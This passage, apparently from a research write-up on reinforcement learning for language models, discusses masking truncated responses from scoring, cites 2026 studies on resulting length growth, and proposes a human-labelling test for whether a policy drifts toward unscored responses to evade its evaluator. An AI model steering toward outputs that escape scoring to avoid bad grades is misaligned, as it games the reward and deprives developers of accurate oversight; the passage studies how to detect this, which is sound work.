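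Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, found a similar pattern when training models to write code. The more truncated responses they masked, the faster responses grew and the closer they came to the cap, though masking only 30% of eligible responses made them grow about as fast as masking all of them. With full masking, performance rose quickly and then declined. It worked better to mask a random share of truncated responses and to keep counting a truncated response as a failure if its last 128 tokens repeated the preceding 128.

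These results show policies drifting toward unscored responses, but they don't show that the policies drifted because this avoided bad scores. Masking also removes training data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which so many responses hit the length cap that masking left too few in each group to compare, and learning stalled. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* suggests that a smaller effective batch may explain why masking brought no gain at longer caps. Masking did no harm there either, which would be surprising if most of the longer responses were ones that would have scored badly.

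A developer can test for evasion more directly by having people label random samples of unscored responses throughout training. If the policy is evading the evaluator, the share of unscored responses should rise while their quality falls relative to scored ones. Restarting training from the same checkpoint and giving every unscored response the worst score should then reverse the rise. If the quality of unscored responses holds steady instead, the policy is more likely to be exploring, and giving them the worst score would suppress good responses.
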